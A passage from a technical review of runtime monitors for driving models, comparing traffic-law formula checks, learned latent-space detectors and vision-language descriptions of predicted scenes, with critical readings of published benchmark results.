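Braking at 3 m/s², the car stops in 13.9² / (2 × 3) = 32.2 m, about 8 m before the line. At 2 m/s², it needs 48.3 m, so it crosses the line after about 4.1 seconds, still moving at 5.8 m/s.

| Braking | Forecast | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 6.4 s, light stays red | +7.8 m | Correct pass |
| 2 m/s² | 6.4 s, light stays red | −8.0 m | Correct alarm |
| 2 m/s² | 3 s, light stays red | +7.3 m | Missed violation |
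| 2 m/s² | 6.4 s, light wrongly turns green after 3.5 s | +3.6 m | Missed violation |

The three-second forecast ends with the car 7.3 m from the line and moving at 7.9 m/s, so it would have to brake at about 4.3 m/s² to stop in time. Engineers could add a rule that limits how hard the car may still need to brake, and that rule could raise an alarm here. But they would have to choose the limit themselves, because the traffic code doesn't set one.

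In the last row, the program works correctly. The car is still 3.6 m short of the line when the forecast light turns green, and the formula places no limit on the car after that. If the forecast is wrong, the result of the check can be wrong too.

Raising the threshold would not solve either problem. An alarm that triggers whenever the margin is below 10 m would catch both missed violations, but it would also reject the safe plan in the first row and every car waiting properly at a red light.

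### Turning the law into a formula

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, use a formula for Article 38(3) of China's road traffic regulations. The article forbids vehicles to pass a red light, with an exception for right turns that do not hinder others. For a car that is not turning right, their version amounts to

□((red and (stop line or junction less than 2 m ahead)) → ◇[0,3](speed < 0.5))

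The 2 m distance and the three-second limit are settings that make the law precise enough to check. They are not in the law itself, and they can change the verdict. In the worked example, the car that brakes at 2 m/s² comes within 2 m of the line after 3.74 seconds and slows below 0.5 m/s 2.96 seconds later. It just satisfies the formula, even though it is by then about 8 m past the line. The verdict is repeatable and traceable, but it conflicts with the plain wording of the article.

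*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), describes work by Rizaldi and colleagues, who wrote several traffic rules in Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies mathematical proofs. They also proved that their rule checker implements those rules correctly, so a programming error cannot hide a violation. The proof does not show that the formula matches the law, or that the table of positions matches the road.

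Some laws are hard to translate into formulas because they are vague. German law, for example, requires a "sufficient distance" from the car ahead. Maierhofer and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, turned this into a formula by drawing on legal experts, court decisions and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, or 50 m at 100 km/h.

Exceptions cause a different problem. A driver normally may not cross a solid line, but may sometimes do so with care to pass a stalled vehicle. If the formula omits this exception, the monitor raises a false alarm, and if it defines the exception too loosely, the monitor misses real violations. One approach adds layers of exceptions to each basic rule. Another, called a rulebook, ranks the rules, so that avoiding a collision takes priority over staying in the lane.

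The rules also vary by place. Most US states allow a right turn at a red light, while some countries forbid it. According to Manas and colleagues, most research covers only part of a traffic code, such as motorway driving or basic signals, and formalising the full code of even one jurisdiction remains daunting. Such a monitor can therefore check only the laws that someone has already formalised.

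### Tests in the Apollo simulator

The best evidence on monitoring with traffic-law formulas comes from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo has separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. Its prediction module already produces a table of where other road users will be and what colour the traffic lights will show, so a monitor doesn't need to extract this information.

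REDriver combines this table with the planned trajectory and computes the margin. If the margin is too small, REDriver changes the trajectory at the earliest moment that causes the problem. In one example, the car approaches a junction at about 7 m/s. The prediction module forecasts that the light will turn red after eight seconds, when the car would be 0.75 m past the line, so REDriver moves an earlier point of the plan back by 7.7 m.

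Sun and colleagues tested it at three simulated junctions where Apollo often broke the traffic-light law, with 100 runs for each setting.

| Junction | Runs that obeyed the law: Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0.9 | REDriver, threshold 1.0 | Share of plans changed at 0.9 | Share changed at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40% | 99% | 80% | 7% | 17% |
| Single-direction | 18% | 96% | 35% | 4% | 43% |
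| T-junction | 45% | 42% | 43% | 8% | 52% |

The check takes less than 2.5 milliseconds on average. The gains at the first two junctions are large, but they came mainly from preventing Apollo from hesitating at green lights, which also breaks the law as formalised. They therefore provide little evidence about whether the check prevents it from running red lights. At the T-junction, even the best threshold raised the pass rate only to 55%, partly because Apollo's stop command overrides the corrected trajectory.

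Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 made REDriver interfere far more often and perform much worse at two of the junctions. Many lawful trajectories have a margin of exactly 1, so the higher threshold flags them too. The margin's unit also varies, so a margin of 1 may be a metre of distance or a metre per second of speed, depending on which part of the formula decides the result.

ProbGuard replaces the margin with a probability. Wang and Wei (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, developed it with Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, who had both worked on REDriver. It reduces each moment of driving to an abstract state, a short list of yes-or-no facts such as "red light ahead" and "vehicle stopped". From recorded runs, it counts how often each state follows another:

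P(next state j | current state i) = (moves from i to j) / (all moves from i)

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown that starts with the trigger and ends in a violation if the response does not come in time. It then calculates the probability that the car will never break a rule and raises an alarm when that probability falls below a threshold.

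ProbGuard forecasts abstract states rather than images or maps, and its forecasts are separate from the planner's predictions.

Wang and Wei tested four requirements in seven scenarios. The car had to stop within ten seconds for a yellow light, within 0.2 seconds when critically close to a red light, and within 20 seconds in a traffic jam. It also had to avoid collisions. The table gives the average time, in seconds, between the warning and the violation.

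| Scenario | ProbGuard, threshold 0.3 | ProbGuard, threshold 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 0.4 | REDriver, threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2. Red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. Collision | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 4. Red light | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5. Red light | 6.22 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 8.04 |
| 6. Collision | 12.57 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
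| 7. Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |

ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation, up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms on safe drives. But at that threshold, three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, too late for most fallbacks. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a different threshold where ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so it is of no practical use. Even at the middle threshold of 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%.

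The yellow-light warning of 15.84 seconds probably includes about ten seconds of grace period. The rule allows the car ten seconds to stop, and the formula counts a violation only when that time runs out. The red-light warning of 13.41 seconds is more impressive, because that rule allows almost no delay.

The comparison with REDriver depends on the thresholds. ProbGuard at 0.3 warned earlier than REDriver at 0.4 in six of seven scenarios. It warned earlier than REDriver at 1.2 in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in two. But a threshold of 1.2 made REDriver change between 17% and 52% of plans in its own tests, so it would probably have raised many false alarms. Without a false-alarm rate for REDriver, the table doesn't show which monitor is better.

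ProbGuard also learned a separate model for each scenario, from only 30 runs. Wang and Wei calculated that a statistical guarantee on its probabilities would require between 185 and 1,016 runs. The tests do not show how well it would work at a junction it was not trained on. Each check took about 100 milliseconds, which is much slower than REDriver but fast enough to run once or twice a second.

### Extracting objects from a predicted scene

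A driving VLA model has no prediction module that outputs a table, so a monitor has to build the table from the predicted scene. X-Mind's overhead sketch makes this easiest, and the boxes and lane lines in FutureSightDrive's frames also help. A raw camera frame needs a separate detector to find the objects, and the detector adds its own errors.

*RedLight-VLA* (2026) suggests how large those mistakes might be. It trains a driving model to output the state of the traffic light and the distance to the stop line as separate tokens. The tokens correctly indicated whether a relevant light was present in 95.3% of cases and its colour in 93.7%, and the distance to the line was off by just under 2.7 m on average. An error of that size could easily change the verdict on a car that stops 1 m short of the line, but not on one that stops 8 m short. A wrong colour, which occurred in about one case in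 16, could reverse the verdict. These figures are for present scenes, and a generated future frame may be harder to read.

A monitor can allow for errors in distance. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate margins from small overhead images of traffic recorded by Waymo. They measured how far the network overestimated the margins in other recordings, then subtracted enough from its estimates to keep them at or below the true margin at least 90% of the time. This method, conformal prediction, assumes that new drives resemble the recordings used for the correction.

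The guarantee held in their tests, but it made the monitor very cautious. For clearance in front of the car over about half a second, the monitor certified 97% of moments as safe. When a formula combined three harder safety conditions, it certified only 2.6%, although 34% were safe. Raising an alarm at every uncertain moment would have made the monitor unusable. The tests used clean drawings of past and present traffic, so they show that a program can check overhead maps, but they didn't test it on predicted ones.

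In the red-light example, subtracting 3 m from every margin would not have caught either missed violation. Both margins would still have been positive, because the errors were in the length of the forecast and the colour of the light, not in distance.

This approach is hardest to apply to latent tokens. A formula needs quantities such as distance and speed, which a latent token doesn't list separately, so the monitor needs a decoder to extract them. LCDrive has no such decoder, and even a perfect one might not recover the colour of a traffic light, because LCDrive's latent tokens summarise the movements of other road users.

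Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, avoid the decoder. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot near an obstacle. A network turns these and the current camera image into vectors, and the condition counts as true if the vectors are close enough:

distance(current vector, nearest reference vector) ≤ ε

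"Always" and "eventually" then work as usual. The monitor detected such conditions with an F1 of 0.80 to 0.85 in a simple navigation task and averaged 0.82 on simulated robot-arm tasks. Kapoor and colleagues did not test it on roads. They acknowledge that people cannot fully interpret the conditions. This removes much of the original advantage, because an engineer can trace the alarm to a set of reference images but not to a measured distance from a stop line.

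### The parts exist, but not the whole system

As of early December 2026, no published monitor appears to apply traffic-law formulas to the scenes a driving model itself generates. *DriveReferee* comes closest. Its driving model generates future video along with candidate trajectories. A rule then tests the car's four corners and centre at every simulated position on each trajectory to detect collisions and departures from the road. If any point enters an occupied or undrivable area, or comes too close to one, the model generates more trajectories and *DriveReferee* uses the rule to search for a safer one.

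However, the rule uses overhead maps, not the generated video. A separate component predicts these maps from the camera frames the car has already recorded. The maps include the future positions of other vehicles, so Yu, Parikh and colleagues do show that a program can check a predicted scene while the car drives. But the maps do not include traffic lights or any other part of traffic law.

A system from the University of Surrey and George Washington University has the opposite gap, because it checks traffic rules but doesn't generate a scene. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the UK Highway Code into formulas for speed, following distance and priority for pedestrians and cyclists. A vision-language model extracts facts such as "wet road" from the current image, and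 a simple model of the car's motion projects the effect of each possible action. Using the formulas as a reward during training raised the share of rule checks that the driving model passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. Dagda and colleagues also used these formulas to grade the model, so an error in a formula would not show up in the score.

Other researchers have checked generated video. In *We'll Fix it in Post* (2025), a vision-language model labels the frames of a generated video, and a program calculates the probability that the sequence satisfies a temporal-logic formula. The paper uses general videos made from text descriptions and does not involve traffic law or a driving model. *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) uses fixed questions to check whether vehicles yield at crossings or cross solid lines, but it evaluates videos offline instead of monitoring a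 moving car.

Each step therefore works in some setting, though often with cleaner input than a driving model's forecast would provide. Nobody has yet measured the recall or false-alarm rate of all the steps together, and errors in the forecast, the extraction and the formula could add up.

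## The case for learned detectors on latent tokens

A learned detector is a small network or statistical model that takes the latent tokens of a predicted scene and returns a risk score. Unlike a monitor that checks the scene against a rule, it does not need a table of objects or a formula, so nobody has to decode the tokens into a picture or decide in advance which distances and speeds matter.

Learned detectors could help most in situations that human drivers understand easily but engineers struggle to express in a formula. For example, a police officer may wave cars through a red light, or roadworks may send traffic across painted lines. A formula can refer to the officer's gesture only if the gesture is in the table, and X-Mind's sketches show other road users as plain rectangles. A detector could learn to recognize such scenes from examples if the latent tokens preserve the relevant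 detail, though LCDrive's might not.

Detectors are also fast. In *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a detector of robot failures took 0.9 milliseconds once the latents were available. A driving model that already predicts latent tokens would supply them without extra computation.

### Three definitions of abnormal

Learned detectors differ mainly in what they treat as abnormal. A density model learns which latents are common in ordinary driving and flags the rare ones. A typical choice is a Gaussian mixture, which describes the training latents as several overlapping clouds. If cloud k has centre μₖ, spread Cₖ and share πₖ of the data, the score of a latent z is

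score(z) = −log Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Cₖ)

where N is the bell-shaped normal density. With a single cloud, this ranks latents in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ))

This distance accounts for how much each number in the latent normally varies. A deviation of 5 gives a distance of 5 for a number with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.5 for a number with a standard deviation of 10.

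Another approach is to compare predictions with what happens next. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, had a robot's world model predict the next 16 observations, then averaged the differences from the real ones:

e = (1/16) Σᵢ |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here x̂ᵢ is the predicted observation i steps ahead and xᵢ is the real one. A detector on latents compares latent vectors in the same way. When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio in the elbow of a simulated robot arm, the error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. The error also jumped when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. Some other changes did not show up in the average error. They also note that the method detects abnormal situations but does not interpret them.

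A monitor that uses prediction error treats anything the world model fails to predict as abnormal, and it has to wait for the real outcome. At ten steps a second, a 16-step comparison takes 1.6 seconds. Some world models also output a standard deviation for each predicted value, and a monitor can use this uncertainty as a risk score without waiting for the outcome. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) combines the two by dividing each error by the predicted standard deviation, so an error counts for less where the world model was uncertain.

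A supervised classifier learns from labelled failures. In its simplest form, it estimates the probability of failure as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that p is high for latents that preceded failures and low for the rest. The classifier flags only latents that resemble the failures in its training data. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) reports that, on the driving model VAD, density models did little or no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.500 and 0.526, while a supervised classifier on a different set of latents reached 0.844.

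### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

Density and prediction-error detectors can train on normal driving alone, which is useful because failures are rare. But they never learn what a failure is. A carnival float on a side street may be unlike anything in the training data yet pose no danger. Tailgating is common in recordings of human drivers, so a density model may score it as normal.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sorts an inspection robot's attempts to read industrial gauges into successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases. The unfamiliar cases involved glare, shadow or blur, and Ho and colleagues class them as not unsafe because the robot took no reading. The known failures, such as a partly hidden needle, were dangerous because they produced wrong readings.

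The reverse error also occurs. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robots, points out that a failure can look familiar to a robot's own model and score as reliable.

One argument for density models is that a car in trouble often ends up somewhere unfamiliar. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, using a small physical car with a steering fault and with delayed processing. The faults pushed the car off its usual line until the camera views became unusual. Without that drift, a score based on camera images could have missed both faults, because each image would still have looked normal. A separate score for the car's dynamics added little to the accuracy of the confidence estimates. However, the warning sign appeared only after the car had begun to go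 wrong, and public roads contain far more harmless variety than a track.

Unfamiliarity may be a better sign of a faulty sensor than of a dangerous plan. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses a world model's uncertainty in simulated driving to choose which camera or sensor inputs to ignore. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian mixture to detect new kinds of scene and a separate supervised network to estimate how wrong a predicted trajectory would be.

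### How LSRE works

*LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the supervised approach to driving. Its detector covers three situations that are awkward to express as rules: construction zones, stopped school buses and emergency vehicles approaching from behind.

The labels come from a vision-language model, which is used only during training and judges one frame in ten. It receives four camera views, the car's state, the car's movement since the last judged frame, and the previous label. Each label also applies to the next nine frames, so at ten frames a second the model judges one frame per second of driving.

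A recurrent world model turns the camera images into a latent z, starting from the prediction it made at the previous moment. It can also run forward without images, predicting each latent from the one before and the car's action.

A small classifier g then gives each latent a margin, which is positive for safe scenes and negative for unsafe ones. Training minimises

loss = average of max(0, δ − y · g(z))

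where y is +1 for a safe scene and −1 for an unsafe one, and δ is the margin that the classifier should reach. With δ = 1, a safe scene that scores 0.3 adds 0.7 to the loss. An unsafe scene with the same score adds 1.3, and an unsafe scene that scores −2 adds nothing. The paper gives the labels as 0 and 1, which is presumably a slip, since a label of 0 would make the loss equal δ whatever the classifier did.

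To look ahead, LSRE runs the world model forward for 50 steps, or five seconds, and adds up the margins:

V = g(z₀) + γ·g(z₁) + γ²·g(z₂) + … + γ⁵⁰·g(z₅₀)

The discount γ, which is at most 1, can give later moments less weight. A negative total means danger. Suppose that γ is 1 and every margin is either +1 or −1. If the scene becomes unsafe after two seconds and stays unsafe, the total is 20 − 31 = −11, so the alarm comes two seconds before the scene becomes unsafe. But if the scene is unsafe for only one second, the total is 41 − 10 = +31, and there is no alarm.

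Cheng and colleagues call V a conservative estimate, but safe moments can cancel out dangerous ones in it. The "always" operator in temporal logic takes the worst moment instead, so it would catch both cases.

When the margin is near zero, the output can flicker between safe and unsafe, so LSRE's last step smooths it with two thresholds. The state changes to unsafe when the margin falls to the lower threshold and back to safe when it rises to the upper one. Between them, the previous state continues. With thresholds of −0.2 and +0.2, the sequence 0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1, 0.3 changes the state twice, rather than four times with a single threshold at zero.

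The paper applies the smoothing to the current margin g but illustrates early warnings with V, and it does not explain how the two combine into one alarm. It also doesn't state where the car's actions come from during the 50 steps, so V may not reflect the planned trajectory.

### LSRE's results in simulation

Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE in CARLA against GPT-5-mini, a general vision-language model that judged every frame. Each of the three hazards had a main set of 100 ten-second clips. Each also had a few-shot set with a different layout and appearance, for which LSRE had only ten training clips.

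| | Main sets: accuracy | Main sets: recall | Few-shot sets: accuracy | Few-shot sets: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSRE | 89.5% | 94.4% | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Vision-language model | 94.1% | 90.4% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Calling every frame safe | 38.5% | 0% | 56.2% | 0% |

On the main sets, LSRE caught more of the unsafe frames than the vision-language model but was less accurate overall because it raised more false alarms. The published figures imply that LSRE flagged about 25% of safe frames in the emergency-vehicle clips, 15% in the construction clips and 6% in the school-bus clips. The vision-language model flagged less than 2% in each.

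LSRE and the vision-language model lost about the same amount of accuracy on the few-shot sets. The vision-language model had not been trained on either set, so the few-shot scenes themselves were probably harder. LSRE's recall fell by seven percentage points and the vision-language model's by less than one, so LSRE's drop in recall looks more like an effect of having few examples.

The main results may also be too favourable. Cheng and colleagues used the same 100 clips per hazard for training, validation and testing, and do not give the split. They report results over 60,000 frames, the total for all six sets, so some test frames may also have been used for training.

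In 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, the classifier alone flagged 8.29% of frames. The two thresholds cut this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds of alarms. The paper does not count separate alarms, so it is unclear how often a fallback would have taken over.

LSRE's typical delay was 9.4 milliseconds on a workstation with a large graphics processor. The vision-language model took 2,917 milliseconds, but that includes the time to send images over a network to a remote server. The gap would probably be smaller if both models ran in the car, although the vision-language model may be too large to run there.

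### How early the warnings come

Cheng and colleagues claim that LSRE warns several seconds before a hazard begins. They marked the start of each hazard by hand, for example when a school bus switches on its stop sign, and defined the lead time as the time from the first unsafe flag to that start.

| Hazard | Lead time, vision-language model | Lead time, LSRE | Safe driving that LSRE flagged per ten-second clip (main / few-shot) |
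|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | 0.05 s | 1.48 s | 1.4 s / 0.6 s |
| Construction zone | 0.25 s | 3.27 s | 0.5 s / 1.4 s |
| School bus | 0.45 s | 2.79 s | 0.2 s / 1.7 s |

(The paper also gives the vision-language model an overall lead of 51.7 milliseconds, but the average of its three category figures is about 251.)

The last column follows from the published accuracy and recall:

share of frames wrongly flagged = (1 − accuracy) − share of unsafe frames × (1 − recall)

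For construction zones and school buses, these amounts are too small to fit the lead times. If the alarm had started about three seconds early and stayed on, LSRE would have flagged about three seconds of safe driving per clip, but it flagged at most 1.7. The first flag may often have been a brief flicker, which counts for as much lead time as a steady warning. Alternatively, the two tests may have used different scores or different boundaries between safe and unsafe. If the early warnings come from V and the low false-alarm rate from the smoothed margin, there is no published false-alarm rate for the early warnings.

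Cheng and colleagues count a warning as correct if a flag occurs between the start and the end of the hazard. A warning that ended before the hazard began would not count, even though lead time measures how far ahead of the hazard a flag came. The reported 99.8% of hazards detected therefore shows that LSRE flagged almost every hazard at some point, but not that it did so early.

In one of the paper's examples, the car turns right at a junction and then meets a stopped school bus. V begins to fall at the start of the turn and crosses zero 3.7 seconds before the marked hazard. The world model may have predicted the bus, or the classifier may have learned that this kind of turn tends to lead to one. A test with the same turn and no bus could distinguish between the two explanations, but the paper does not include one.

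LSRE also detects hazards rather than bad plans. A school bus with its stop sign out counts as unsafe from the moment the sign appears, and the tests do not compare a car that plans to stop with one that plans to drive past. A monitor that raised an alarm in both cases would trigger the fallback even when the car already planned to stop.

LSRE uses a separate forecast, so its results don't show whether a similar classifier would work on the latent tokens that a planner produces for itself.

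### Thresholds and evidence from robots

Conformal prediction, which Hoxha and colleagues used to correct their margins, can also set a detector's alarm threshold from normal runs alone. Suppose an engineer records 19 normal runs, notes the highest risk score in each and sets the threshold at the second highest of these scores. If a new normal run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10% per run. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor will catch.

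Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used this method on a two-armed robot that connects cables in a data centre. They trained a world model only on normal runs and used the average standard deviation of its predicted latents as the risk score. They also scored the same runs by prediction error and with a density model.

| Score | Failures flagged | Normal runs passed |
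|---|---|---|
| World-model uncertainty | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Density | 91.3% | 86.8% |
| Prediction error | 87.5% | 88.3% |

The differences are too small to rank the methods. The test had nine failures and seven normal runs, so one failure is worth 11 percentage points. The percentages are averages over 32 ways of dividing the same few normal runs. A technician controlled the robot remotely, so none of the failures came from an autonomous policy.

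In one run, the uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable. But it also rose during grab attempts that the operator abandoned, which were rare in training but were not failures. Ward and colleagues warn that harmless changes, such as a different background colour, could cause false alarms, and that worn hardware or a new environment can invalidate the conformal guarantee. Weather, new cities and sensor ageing would pose the same problem for a car.

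*Foresight* is closer to what a monitor for a driving model would need, because it predicts what will follow from the robot's planned actions. A separate world model takes recent camera images and the next block of actions and predicts a latent. A supervised detector then uses the sequence of predicted latents to estimate the probability that the task will fail. The detector is trained on whole runs labelled as success or failure, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

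Zhang and colleagues let the threshold vary over the course of a task:

threshold(t) = μₜ + q · σₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at time t, σₜ is the spread of those scores, and conformal prediction sets q. This time-based threshold suits a robot that repeats the same task in roughly the same order. Car journeys don't share a timeline, so a driving monitor would probably need a fixed threshold or one that depends on the situation.

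On three sets of simulated tasks, *Foresight* had AUROCs of 0.89, 0.84 and 0.76, while the best detectors that used the robot policy's own latents scored 0.91, 0.83 and 0.72. The separate forecast helped only slightly, and only on the two sets with longer tasks. On real robots, *Foresight* scored between 0.79 and 0.93 and led in three of four settings. A version that used each moment in isolation scored 0.50 to 0.59, so the history of a run seems to matter.

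The separate forecast is also slow to compute. *Foresight* takes about 184 milliseconds per check on a data-centre processor, and the world model accounts for more than 99% of that time. LSRE takes 9.4 milliseconds in total, which shows that a smaller world model can be much faster, but the two systems perform different tasks on different hardware.

A detector trained on one policy may not work on another. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on a robot policy called π₀.₅ and tested it on another called ACT, it had an AUROC of 0.94. A detector trained on ACT and tested on π₀.₅ scored 0.56, close to chance. The researchers suggest that π₀.₅ often recovers from mistakes, for example by returning for a toy it missed, and that the detector trained on ACT classifies these recoveries as failures because its training data included few of them. A carmaker that updates its driving model might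 therefore have to retrain the detector.

Training data would be harder to collect on the road. Roughly 40% to 60% of the simulated robot attempts failed, which gave Zhang and colleagues plenty of examples of failure. Serious driving failures are rare, and a detector cannot learn reliably from only a few examples.

Simulation could supply more training examples. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors the Apollo driving system with a learned collision predictor. It searches for situations that the predictor gets wrong, generates similar ones in CARLA and retrains the predictor on them. On dangerous situations that the predictor had previously missed, this raised its F1 by up to 13.2 percentage points more than other ways of choosing scenarios. *EvoEye* learns from how Apollo's modules interact over time rather than from predicted scenes, but developers could try the same search with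 a detector on latent tokens.

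## The case for vision-language models that describe predicted frames

A driving model that predicts future scenes as images produces no text to check. A second model, a vision-language model called the describer, can turn the predicted frame into text that a program or an engineer can read.

A vision-language model may also recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. Suppose the predicted frame shows a ladder sliding off the roof of the van ahead. A traffic-rule formula would cover this only if someone had already added ladders to it, and a learned detector would need examples of something similar. A vision-language model may need neither the rule nor the examples, because it has learned about ladders, vans and falling objects from its general training data. Engineers can also change what it looks for by editing its instructions.

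### From a predicted frame to a verdict

In this monitor, a world model predicts one or more frames, a vision-language model describes them in text, and a judge decides from the text whether to raise an alarm. The judge can be the same vision-language model or a much simpler program, depending on the form of the text.

| Form of the text | Example | Judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free description | "A ladder is sliding off the van ahead" | A language model | May leave out or invent details |
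| Answers to fixed questions | "Is anyone in the car's lane? Yes" | A list of answers that trigger an alarm | Misses whatever nobody asked about |
| Relations | (vehicle, within 25 m, own car) | A logical formula | Covers few objects and distances |

A free description can include the ladder even if nobody planned for it. Fixed questions cover it only if someone thought to ask about loose loads, and relations can include it only if "ladder" is in the vocabulary.

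### FOREWARN narrates a robot's options

No one appears to have published the recall and false-alarm rate of such a monitor on a driving model's own predicted frames. The closest test used a robot arm. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *From Foresight to Forethought*, built a system called FOREWARN for a robot whose control policy can produce the right movement but doesn't reliably choose it. The system has four steps:

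1. The policy proposes 100 action plans, and a clustering program reduces them to six typical ones.
2. A separate world model predicts a sequence of latents for each plan.
3. A vision-language model with 11 billion parameters narrates each sequence in a sentence, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle".
4. The same model compares the six narrations with the task instruction and picks a plan.

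If zᵢ is the sequence of latents for plan i, the choice is

chosen plan = arg maxᵢ R(narration(zᵢ), instruction)

where R stands for how well the narrated outcome suits the instruction. The model never calculates R as a number. It answers a multiple-choice question instead.

The describer in FOREWARN works from predicted latents instead of predicted pictures. A small added layer converts each latent into a token that the language model can process. To train this connection, Wu and colleagues wrote narrations by hand for about 300 recorded attempts per task, including failures. A similar method might work for LCDrive, whose latent tokens have no decoder, but someone would have to write the matching descriptions of traffic.

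The robot had to pick up a cup, lift a bag of chips without crushing them, and put a fork in a bowl. Wu and colleagues then changed the instructions. For example, they said the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to grasp the rim.

| Method | Success with original instructions (cup / bag / fork) | Success with new instructions (cup / bag / fork) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% / 20% / 10% | 50% / 40% / 30% |
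| FOREWARN | 80% / 70% / 70% | 80% / 70% / 60% |
| Narration without a world model | 40% / 20% / 20% | 30% / 50% / 20% |
| Vision-language model that picks a plan without narrating | 80% / 40% / 50% | 30% / 40% / 30% |
| Classifier on the same latents | 80% / 70% / 70% | 0% / 10% / 20% |

Wu and colleagues summarise the gain over the policy alone as more than 30%. The gain was 50 to 60 percentage points with the original instructions and 30 points with the new ones. The tests were small, and although the paper reports 20 trials per result, its error margins are consistent with ten.

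With the original instructions, a plain classifier did as well as FOREWARN. Narration helped only when the definition of a good outcome changed. Comparing FOREWARN with the classifier in that case is rather unfair, because the classifier did not receive the instruction and had been trained to select outcomes that were now wrong. The vision-language model without narration is a better comparison, since it received the new instruction and still performed no better than the policy alone.

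FOREWARN can also act as a monitor that accepts or rejects a single plan before the robot moves. On the cup and bag tasks, it caught 89% of failures and wrongly rejected 24% of good plans. With new instructions, it caught 78% of failures and wrongly rejected 27% of good plans, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 23%.

The training mattered a great deal. FOREWARN's narrations were correct in 82% of cases. GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model without this training, was correct in only 35% when it described pictures decoded from the same world model. Low picture quality was probably part of the problem, since the world model works with images of 64 by 64 pixels. But GPT-4o was correct in only 52% of cases even when it described real camera images of what happened. It often got the point of contact wrong, for example by reporting that the robot gripped the edge of the bag when it held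 the middle.

### Driving models that reason over imagined frames

*Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to driving. Its model, VLA-World, starts from the same base network as FutureSightDrive. It plans the next half-second of driving, generates the camera frame that should follow, writes out the risks in that frame, and then produces a three-second trajectory.

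VLA-World had an average trajectory error of 0.83 m and a collision rate of 0.16%, compared with 0.96 m and 0.40% for FutureSightDrive on the same test. Under a different scoring method, VLA-World's error was 0.30 m. The error rose to 0.68 m without the generated frame and to 0.85 m without the written reasoning, which suggests that both help. However, the complete pipeline had an error of 0.71 m without its final stage of reinforcement learning, so if the reduced versions also skipped that stage, the generated frame did not reduce the error.

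VLA-World is a poor template for an independent monitor, because the planner evaluates its own forecast and could repeat its oversights. Its training rewards don't check whether the written reasoning matches the predicted frame. One of them favors agreement between the first half-second plan and the final trajectory, which could make the model less likely to reject its first plan.

ImagiDrive separates the forecast from the planner. In the design by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ImagiDrive*, a vision-language model proposes a trajectory and a separate world model generates video of what would follow. The planner then receives the frames for 0.5 and 1 second ahead and proposes a new trajectory. The loop runs up to five times but stops early if the plan has nearly stopped changing:

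change = average over t of |new positionₜ − old positionₜ| / |old positionₜ|

Positions are relative to the car. The loop stops when the change falls below 5%, and a final step then selects the trajectory whose direction is closest to the average of all the proposals.

Li and colleagues tested ImagiDrive in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts the car into near-collisions. The loop reduced the collision rate from 66.8% to 59.5% with one vision-language model as the planner, and from 48.6% to 44.9% with a stronger one.

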